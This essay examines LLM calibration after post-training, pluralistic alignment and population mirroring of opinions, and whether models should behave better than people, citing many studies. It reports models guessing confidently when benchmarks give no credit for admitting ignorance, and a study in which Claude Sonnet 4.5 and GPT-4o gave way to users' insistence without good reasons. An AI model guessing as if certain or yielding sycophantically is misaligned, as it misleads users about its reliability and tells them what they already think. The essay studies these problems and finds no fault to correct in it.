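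So calibrated sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The man who always gives his best guess and says how likely it is to be right is honest, but he fails Nakkiran's calibration test. DeepSeek-V3 may have been calibrated but not honest when it gave its three dates.

### When somebody relies on the probabilities

A lot of software treats a model's probabilities as confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses. In a cascade, a cheap model passes a question to a stronger one when its confidence is low. Other programs withhold answers below some level of confidence, or generate several answers and keep the one with the highest confidence.

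Suppose a cascade handles 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. Its cheap model gets 95% of the easier 500 right and 70% of the harder 500, and its probabilities match these rates. The cascade passes a question to a stronger model when the cheap model's confidence is below 80%, so the stronger model gets the 500 harder questions. If the cheap model's log-odds are multiplied by 2.5, the factor that Kadavath and colleagues had to undo, its confidence on the harder questions rises from 70% to 89% and the cascade passes on nothing. About 150 wrong answers then go through that the stronger model would have had a chance to correct.

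Nobody lied in this example. The engineers treated the model's stated confidence as a calibrated probability when it no longer was one, and they could fix the cascade by raising the threshold from 80% to 95%. I would blame the system around the model, or the documentation, before the model's honesty. It is still an alignment failure if alignment means doing what the operator intended, because the operator wanted hard questions to go to the stronger model and they didn't.

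Moving the threshold or changing the temperature works only if the model remains more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, because neither can restore that ordering once it is lost. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics can damage this ordering. They took pairs of the model's answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the right answer was more predictable to the model. As training went on, accuracy rose and this measure fell. They attribute the fall to the usual algorithm, which pushes right answers up and wrong ones down by the same amount, even when the model already ranks them correctly.

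People who doubt an answer may also ask again in a new chat and take the same answer as confirmation. A sharpened model will give the same answer ten times out of ten, even on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Asking the model to check its own work has a similar weakness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

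These cases weaken the defence without refuting it. A peaked distribution removes information that the base model provided, and people who don't know this will be misled, even though the distribution isn't itself a false statement. If a developer offers token probabilities to customers, or users have good reason to treat repeated answers as evidence, the developer should keep those signals informative or tell people that they aren't.

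### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (three of the four work at OpenAI) attribute much of the problem to how benchmarks are scored. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess a date at random and earn 1/365 of a point on average, so it scores better by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gives partial credit at best. Scoring that gives no credit for admitting ignorance assigns one point to each of the top two outcomes in the Model Spec's ranking and zero to each of the bottom three.

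Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in every question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure loses a full point. An evaluator who asked the same question at many different targets could work out the model's confidence from where it stopped answering.

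The argument about incentives is sound but incomplete. It doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks rather than from preference tuning or skewed training text. It may also understate developers' responsibility. They can't change every leaderboard, but they choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

The same paper also claims that a language model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated, which seems to reverse the complaint. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made a similar argument. The argument starts with facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many never appear at all, and the model still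 produces dates for those because the training text gives dates.

Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" here to mean only that strings above a certain probability make up about the same share of the model's own text as of real text. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will fail this requirement if writers seldom say so. It can still be factually calibrated, for example by being right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. Factual calibration therefore doesn't force a model to state falsehoods, and a developer who wants fewer of them has no reason to give it up. The argument does show why a base model shouldn't be the standard of honesty, since it writes false birthdays in the same tone as true ones, even though its probabilities may be excellent.

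### Repairs

If log loss produces calibration, more training with log loss should restore it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models already trained with RLHF or DPO. The researchers argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, so that the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is right. They measured expected calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Further training on questions with known answers reduced this error from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% without reducing accuracy. When the researchers trained harder for accuracy, however, it began to conflict with calibration, and they had to add an explicit penalty for miscalibration.

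Another option, if the developer still has the base model, is to use it to correct the post-trained model's confidence, as *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes.

These methods mostly suit short answers. For models that reason at length, researchers have tried changing the reward instead. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, with a reward for correctness alone. On a mathematics contest, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of the calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence predated this training.

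One fix is to have the model state a confidence q with its answer and to score both. For example, a reward could give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, which is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so in theory accuracy and honest confidence don't conflict.

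In practice, Ma and colleagues found that a reward of this type improved calibration but left the model less accurate than correctness-only training did. They trace this conflict to the shared gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. Changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, but an overconfident model needs its confidence lowered. They therefore gave the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, each affecting only its own tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy stayed comparable to that of correctness-only training.

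The confidence a model states can be arbitrary. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined a Llama model trained with other researchers' scoring-rule method to report its confidence. For the same answer, the model put substantial probability on several different confidence figures. The figure also changed when the model phrased the answer differently.

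Yu and colleagues therefore train the agreement between samples. The model answers each question eight times. Besides the usual point for being right, a right answer earns more the more of the other seven agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more the fewer agree. After training on 10,000 questions, they computed the average calibration error over four sets of questions, three of which were unlike the training set:

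| Model family | Before | Correctness reward | Scoring-rule reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

The scoring-rule column measures stated confidence and the others measure agreement, so they aren't strictly comparable. Another method based on stated confidence came close to the agreement reward on Qwen (0.122) and Mistral (0.133), though Mistral's accuracy on one set of questions dropped from 42% to 19%. The correctness reward hardly changed the error in any model family, which suggests that the damage Ma and colleagues saw depends on the task and the length of training. On the questions it was trained for, Llama was less accurate under the agreement reward (27%) than under the correctness reward (31%).

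The agreement reward also has an odd effect on honesty, because it teaches a model to vary its wrong answers across samples. This is very useful to a program that samples eight replies and withholds the answer when they disagree. But a person who asks once, like the user who asked for Kalai's birthday, still gets one unhedged reply. To help that person, the model has to express its doubt in words.

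### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test stated confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

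de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cites a similar finding from another test, ForecastBench, on which AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled humans by July 2026. (He works with a company that builds such agents.)

These systems are post-trained, so post-training does not prevent a model from giving useful probabilities in words. It is less clear how much the model itself contributes to the forecasts. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a leading chatbot inside a program that guides it through a long process of research. The base versions of these models don't compete in the tournament, so we can't tell from the results whether they would have done better or worse.

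A good score is also not the same as good calibration. Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, as log loss does, and this rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as being calibrated. Suppose that half of the questions in a tournament concern events with an 80% chance of happening, and the other half events with a 20% chance. Four forecasters can tell the two halves apart to different degrees, or report what they see with different confidence:

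| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | yes | 0.500 |
| 90% and 10% | no, overconfident | 0.545 |
| 50% on everything | yes | 0.693 |
| 99% and 1% | no, very overconfident | 0.929 |

The forecaster who says 90% and 10% is overconfident but easily beats the one who always says 50%, even though the latter is perfectly calibrated. Extreme overconfidence, however, leads to very bad scores. Since the best bots tied with professionals, they probably weren't as overconfident as the last forecaster in the table, but they may well resemble the second. Combining ten forecasts also hides some overconfidence, because it pulls extreme figures towards the middle, so a team can be better calibrated than its members. To find out how overconfident the bots are, Metaculus would have to plot each bot's forecasts against how often the events happened, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's answers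 in 2023.

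## Should a model's answers mirror how people's views are spread?

Many questions, such as whether a city should close more streets to cars, have no answer key, so researchers who want a human standard compare a model's answers with what people think. A model can take account of disagreement among people in more than one way, and post-training can move it closer to one and further from another.

### Three kinds of pluralism

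In *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for a model to represent people with different values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate these in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, with a hypothetical city divided over car-free streets. In the example, 50% of people want many more such streets, 30% want more of them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access.

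- A model with Overton pluralism sets out all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A model with steerable pluralism takes up a perspective on request. If the user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, it argues consistently from that priority.
- A model with distributional pluralism gives one position per answer, and over many conversations it gives the three positions in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. This is population matching adopted as a goal.

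Sorensen and colleagues place an answer inside the window of reasonable answers if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a large part of the population would agree with it. Developers may still exclude answers for safety. The scheme does not cover questions with a verifiable answer, so an Overton-pluralistic model does not have to present the flat Earth as an option.

On the earlier 60/40 question, Model A shows distributional pluralism, while Model B, which says yes 99% of the time, does not. Model C's reply, "about 60% say yes", is closest to Overton pluralism, but it gives the share of people who hold each view and leaves out their reasons. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding such figures to Overton answers, because a bare list of views can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one.

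Steerability concerns what a model does when asked, so it is compatible with either Overton or distributional pluralism. But those two conflict as default behaviour, because a single answer can't both include all the views and express only one.

### What the opinion surveys found

The best-known evidence on models and public opinion is now dated. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls. They compared the models' token probabilities with the answers of Americans overall and of 60 demographic groups.

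The options in such polls usually form a scale, so the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far along the scale probability has to move. Suppose everyone picks "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option is one step away, and a model that always picks the fourth is three steps away. Total variation distance would give both the worst possible score. Dividing each Wasserstein distance by the largest possible one, three steps, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the models scores of 0.67 and 0.

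All nine models resembled the American public less than any of the 60 groups did. OpenAI's post-trained models generally scored lower than its base models. The table compares a base model, davinci, with the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
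| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. In these figures the shift is only relative, because text-davinci-003 matches every group, including liberals, less well than davinci does. The model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. On contentious topics, that option tended to be the most common answer among liberals and moderates, so the model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. AI21's post-trained model showed no shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, which suggests that the shift came from how OpenAI trained its models. The raters in OpenAI's published work were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65, but the company's commercial models may have had different raters.

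Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubt that such scores reveal whose views a model reflects. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. The models tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models split their answers almost evenly among the options on every question.

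A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to represent divided groups best, since an even split scores well wherever people disagree. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data too. The base models had seemed closest to moderates, poorer people, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers were the nearest to an even split. They had seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly, and these groups' answers were the furthest from an even split. Post-trained models varied their answers more from question to question, but only the largest came clearly closer to the census. Some of the accuracy that base models lose in post-training may therefore have come only from their near-even answers.

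Sorensen and colleagues made their own comparison in 2024, using an international opinion survey and a 120-item personality questionnaire. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. A lower distance means a closer match.

| Model | Americans, before | Americans, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
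|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Alpaca version) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The distance grew in every case but one, GPT-3 on the personality test, and Sorensen and colleagues aren't sure that the two GPT-3 models are a true pair. Results for Japan and Germany showed the same pattern. But the base models didn't match Americans closely either. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from Americans. The comparison also relied on multiple-choice probabilities, which tend to be the least accurate way to get a post-trained model's description of a group.

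In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models to predict survey answers directly. They used 3,229 Pew questions, each paired with the answers of particular groups. Each prompt named a group, and the model was trained to match the distribution of that group's answers. On questions about new topics, the Wasserstein distance between Llama 3 70B's predictions and the real answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094. An even split across the answers would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same people about 0.031, so training closed roughly two fifths of the gap between the model and a real survey. The gains were about as large for groups left out of the training data, such as some age groups.

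Suh and colleagues want to help survey designers pilot their questions, and their model predicts how answers are distributed within the group that the prompt names. A developer could want a model to make these predictions without wanting it to answer ordinary users in the same proportions.

Matching the share of people who give each answer to a question also doesn't guarantee that a model can simulate different people. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used an experiment in which each participant chose a colour for a word twice, so they could compare the variation within one person's answers to the variation between people. If identical people each answered at random, all the variation would be within each person. None of the ten open models they tested produced simulated people who differed from each other as much as real people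 do. Preference-tuned versions mostly did no better than the others, or did worse.

### Fewer different answers, more views in each

A survey question forces a model to pick one option, but in conversation it can write several paragraphs. Post-training can make these longer answers more similar to each other while increasing the variety within each one.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each. The chat model's answers to a question were about twice as similar to one another in wording as the base model's (0.36 against 0.17, where 1 means the same words), and eleven times as long. GPT-4 then classified the position each answer took. The base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

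The hypothetical city shows how such a change scores under the two definitions. Suppose a base model gives one position per answer, in exactly the right proportions across its answers, and its post-trained version always explains all three positions.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the city's views | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the city's views in one answer | 1 in 3 | 3 in 3 |

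The distance is 1 because, as with Model C's sentence, nobody in the survey gave that answer. The post-trained model has lost all its alignment by the distributional definition, but has gone from partial to full coverage by the Overton definition. Both scores are correct, since someone who wants simulated residents can no longer get them by asking the question repeatedly, while someone who asks once now hears about two positions that the base model would have left out.

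The post-trained model's answer no longer shows how common each view is, which anyone could have estimated from enough samples of the base model. Lake and colleagues looked for other losses by asking GPT-4 how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered. Base answers containing something the chat model had left out were usually unhelpful, such as a stray block of code. They conclude that post-training mostly filters and combines what the base model would have said. But GPT-4 is also post-trained, and might judge a view unhelpful because post-training had taught it to avoid that view.

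Covering both sides isn't always an improvement. One of the controversial questions was about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a balanced answer would mislead people. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage, the share of people's views that an answer includes, with validity, the share of the answer's views that people really hold or can defend. An answer that lists the city's three positions and invents a fourth has 100% coverage and 75% validity. Adding views never lowers coverage, so scoring a model on coverage alone encourages padding.

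Later benchmarks compare answers with views collected from people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of them. OvertonBench uses human judgements of whether an answer represents a view. PluralEval extracts opinions from public discussions and checks which ones an answer expresses.

Results depend heavily on how the test is worded. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one-sided responses often score higher than balanced ones when a judge model predicts whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view. The researchers changed the instructions so that the judge rewarded a response for including the user's view among others. The higher scores for one-sided responses may help explain a result cited in *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), that models with better Overton coverage tended to be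 less politically neutral. That paper interprets the result as showing that covering many views differs from being centrist. It could also mean that people feel better represented by an answer that takes their side.

### The case for mirroring

Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of the people they serve, because many societies value that diversity in itself. They also object to treating disagreement among raters as noise. If 40% of people prefer a different answer because their values differ, averaging away their preference discards information about what people want.

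Preference tuning can also impose a kind of majority rule that nobody chose. The reward tilt can turn a 60% preference among raters into an answer the model gives 99% of the time, and the raters may not resemble the public. People who lose an election know there was a vote, but a user who gets the majority's answer has no way of knowing that a large minority preferred another.

This is more serious for a popular model than for a columnist who always takes the same side, because the model reaches a large part of the public. If a million people ask the 60/40 question, 400,000 get a no from Model A, but only 10,000 get one from Model B. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the opinions in a model's answers can shape what users believe. If they do, B could gradually turn a 60% majority into a much larger one, whereas A would not steadily push users towards unanimity. Sorensen and colleagues cite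 a related concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system and the same people lose out every time.

These arguments show what is wrong with Model B, but they don't show that Model A is the best alternative. Santurkar and colleagues call their survey test a probe and advise developers not to optimise for it blindly, since a model that matched the public perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues think a closer match is sometimes the right aim, but mostly for simulations, trial runs of surveys and studies of culture. They say random variation would be unwelcome in customer support, for example.

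### Harmful views and the limits of the window

If one person in ten approves of some form of cruelty, a model that mirrors the population must give approving answers a tenth of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest applying the Overton window first and matching the population only within it. Suppose that 50% of people hold one view, 40% hold another, and 10% endorse the cruelty. The developer would remove the last group and rescale the rest to about 56% and 44%. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) propose something similar for systems that represent several perspectives. Such a system need not give a harmful perspective equal standing and can instead treat it as a risk or an objection to deal with.

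This answers the objection but weakens the idea of mirroring. An answer counts as reasonable, and so falls inside the window, if a large part of the population agrees with it. A cruel view that 45% of people hold would therefore qualify unless the developer's own restrictions kept it out. Somebody has to make a moral judgement before counting views, as we would expect from Gabriel's argument about existing choices. The number of people who hold each view then matters only among views that the developer has already found acceptable.

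### Which population?

When a prompt names a group, as in Suh and colleagues' training, the target population is clear. An ordinary user who asks about car-free streets doesn't name a group, so the population could be the city, the country, everyone who speaks the language or everyone who uses the model. Each would give different proportions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can align a system with "the values of humanity" at any useful level of detail, because humanity has no single set of values.

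Wu and Bodhwani recommend separating two choices that earlier papers often mixed up. One is what the model should do with disagreement, for which they use the three kinds of pluralism. The other is whose answers define success, which may be those of a population as a whole, a country or region, or a subgroup. Claims about one reference don't carry over to another. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and a model gets both exactly the wrong way round:

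| Share saying yes | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

The total variation distance is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group. A user who never mentions a group would notice nothing wrong, but the model would misrepresent either group if a prompt named it.

A model can also score a small distance while leaving out a minority's answer. If a group divides 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Anyone who favours mirroring because it protects minorities should check the rare answers separately.

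Smaller groups reveal more of these errors, but surveys contain fewer people from each. Suh and colleagues estimated how far a group's survey answers would move with a new sample of respondents. The distance was 0.018 for college graduates and 0.043 for people who had not finished high school. Adding religion, region and age to the description would soon leave too few respondents to determine which answers the model is supposed to match.

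Researchers have tried to match the distribution of people's views more often than they have studied Overton pluralism. Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, 29 stated both a goal and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Ten of these tried to match the distribution of views in a country or region, and five tried to match that of a subgroup. Only four studied Overton pluralism, and all of them treated people as a single population, so none tested whether the views that count as reasonable differ between countries or groups.

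Ratto and colleagues add that some people have more power than others to decide which opinions seem legitimate, so a survey doesn't neutrally record what people would think under fair conditions. A model that copies the survey's distribution may repeat old exclusions while appearing impartial. They suggest weighting perspectives by expertise and fairness as well as frequency, showing users which populations and data an answer draws on, and letting users choose the population. Weighting may well be justified, but the model then mirrors its designers' idea of a fair public instead of the actual one. Ratto and colleagues accept this, and say that these are policy choices that statistics can't settle. Letting users choose the population turns distributional pluralism into a form of steerability, which avoids the problem for users who choose, but the developer still has to pick a default for everyone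 else.

Opinion also changes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) points out that people today would find a system built on an earlier century's moral consensus repressive, and that keeping it in use would hold society to that consensus. The paper proposes a way to update a model's picture of people's values without collecting all the data again. A regularly updated model would keep up with opinion, but it would never contribute an argument for changing it.

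### What one user sees

A perfect match shows only across many answers, and most people see just one. Someone who asks Model A the 60/40 question gets a randomly drawn yes or no, and nothing in the answer shows that the next person may get the opposite. If the question is whether to take a job abroad, two people in identical situations could get opposite advice for no reason. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* gives the example of a Californian voter who wonders how a ballot measure will do. A single simulated vote would be no use to that voter, who needs a forecast of the split.

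One reply is that a model can represent different views fairly over time. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) proposes "temporal pluralism" for systems that make a series of decisions for a group, so that different members get their way on different occasions. If a system plans ten outings for a club that is split 60/40 between walking and museums, it can plan six walks and four museum visits. This is fairer than ten walks, and it works because the same people experience all ten decisions. A million strangers who each ask one question don't share a series of decisions, so someone who disagrees with the yes he received gains nothing when another person receives a no.

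Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe a worse possibility. Suppose that users reveal their own opinion when they ask, and that the model agrees with each of them. Among 100 users, 60 favour yes and hear yes, and 40 favour no and hear no. The model's overall share of yes is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

which matches the population exactly. Model A also says yes 60% of the time, but it does so whatever the user thinks, so its answers often contradict the person asking. Population matching gives both models a perfect score, although one of them never exposes anybody to a different view. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the answers given to users with a particular opinion, because the total over all users is the same.

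Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how readily two models give way to users. In each conversation, a user asked for guidance while expressing a contestable opinion, then insisted on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. When Claude changed its position, coders judged that it had good reasons in only 18% of cases and had simply given way in 49%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11% and 62%.

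These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers wrote the conversations to apply pressure, and the coders had to count ambiguous cases as giving in. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a fault. Newer models have since replaced the two tested. The study also never measured how well either model matched a population, so it illustrates only half of the argument, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the experiment, and a model can match the public well while telling everyone what they already think.

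Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to mark the limits of any view it expresses, to point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and to change its position only in response to reasons. They admit that people will disagree about what counts as a good reason, and that a scoring guide written by researchers will favour researchers' standards. An Overton answer already meets the first two demands. If it also states the size of each camp, it gives every user the information that Model A spreads over thousands of conversations. So on contested public questions, the arguments for mirroring better support this kind of answer, which leaves out no minority, doesn't push everyone the same way, and doesn't leave the view a user sees to chance.

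A model that reports how views are spread still needs a reference population, but it can name the one it uses ("in a national poll last year") so the user can judge whether those people are relevant. If the model instead gave a randomly drawn opinion, naming the population would make the answer stop sounding like an opinion.

Mirroring is easier to justify when an answer can include only one option and none of the options is wrong or harmful. If a million people asked for a novel to read on holiday, a list of every reasonable novel would be useless, and a model like B would recommend the same book to nearly all of them. A model that varied its recommendations roughly as readers' tastes vary would serve each person about as well, without drawing readers away from other writers.

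## When is departing from human behaviour an improvement, and when is it an error?

Post-training improves a model when it removes human behaviour that would make the model worse at its job. People lie, judge strangers by their group and make mistakes with numbers, and an assistant that did these things as often as people do would serve its users badly. A model can still copy people where no answer is wrong, for example by recommending novels that match the spread of readers' tastes. Removing bad behaviour leads to an error only if the model also predicts that people behave as well as it does.

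### The case for behaving better than people

Data about how people behave cannot by themselves show how an assistant ought to behave. Suppose that 60% of private used-car sellers conceal a known fault. To conclude that an assistant selling cars should conceal faults 60% of the time, we would also have to assume that an assistant ought to behave as people do. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

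The missing premise is also implausible. A base model learns from text that contains lies, prejudice and mistakes, and its training rewards it for reproducing them as often as they occur. Users rarely want that. Someone who asks an assistant to check her tax return wants it to find the errors that most people make, and someone who pastes in a furious email may hope for a calmer draft than he could write himself. When post-training made GPT-4 less likely to repeat popular misconceptions, it made the model's answers less like those of people who hold them, and it would be odd to count that against the model.

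In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, which for a general-purpose chatbot are those of a good assistant. They think RLHF already works this way, although developers describe it as matching human preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it as users, so their choices are evidence about a standard. On this view, similarity to the average person isn't even a rough measure of success.

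The good assistant they sketch does more than most people manage. It stays aware that it may not know what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to the person who has to live with them. It can put a person's deeper values ahead of an immediate request. If a user wants to hurt somebody out of anger, the assistant might try to talk the user out of it, and it might refuse if asked to do the harm itself.

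Leibo and colleagues also reject imitation as a goal, but they doubt that one standard of good conduct could suit every setting. They define a norm by what a community conventionally encourages or discourages, which can differ from what its members do. Many people might drop litter on an empty beach and still disapprove of littering. These norms vary from place to place. In one example, a phone has two apps, "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that run on the same language model. A crude joke could be fine in the comedy app and out of place in the other, and a user who opens the comedy app has accepted its norms. Leibo and colleagues warn that a single standard for all uses would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that tries to please everyone but satisfies nobody. They complain that most chatbots already talk like a corporate customer service representative in every setting.

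Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want different standards for different systems, negotiated among the people they affect. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge more openly that leaving standards to communities is risky, because what a community considers appropriate isn't always morally good. Slave-owning societies, for example, considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that unrewarding chores at work fall mostly on women, who volunteer, are asked and agree more often than men. An office assistant that learned its colleagues' sense of who should take the minutes would learn this bias too. Replacing "what people do" with "what people approve of" therefore doesn't fully escape Hume's problem.

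### Why good conduct still needs accurate beliefs

Inferring "people are honest" from "people ought to be honest" is just as invalid as the reverse, and a model with a normative bias in effect makes this inference. The case for better conduct doesn't support it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own proposal depends on avoiding it, because an assistant has to use people's behaviour to work out what they want.

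AI researchers often do this with a formula in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β U(c))

where U(c) is how much the person values the choice and β is how reliably they pick what they value most. The formula allows for random slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real mistakes are systematic, since people fear losses more than they value equal gains, react to how somebody words the options, and misjudge very small and very large probabilities.

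A hypothetical pension scheme shows how this can mislead an assistant. An employer enrols its staff at a contribution of 3% of salary, and 80% of them never switch to the 8% option. With β at 1, the formula implies that the typical employee values the lower rate by ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more than the higher one. If most of them never opened the form, their behaviour reveals almost nothing about what they value. An assistant that treated this behaviour as a preference would advise people to save too little.

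### Models that expect people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this kind of mistake. The study started with about 13,000 choices between gambles and kept the 9,831 in which participants saw the probabilities and got feedback. At least 15 people had answered each one. The rational benchmark was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so a person who maximises expected value prefers it to a certain $4. Plenty of people would take the $4.

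The researchers gave the models three tasks: to predict one participant's choice, to predict the share of participants who chose each gamble, and to choose as if they were participants themselves. The table shows results for the first task when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
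| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that the participant would take the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems, but people took it about three quarters of the time. The other two tasks gave similar results, though the models were slightly less rational when estimating shares. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

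Reasoning step by step had a mixed effect on accuracy. For Llama 3 70B, it raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.53 to 0.61 but also raised the mean squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern. When they reasoned, the models gave the same answer to a given problem almost every time, so their predictions were nearly all or nothing. Squared error, like log loss, penalises this overconfidence.

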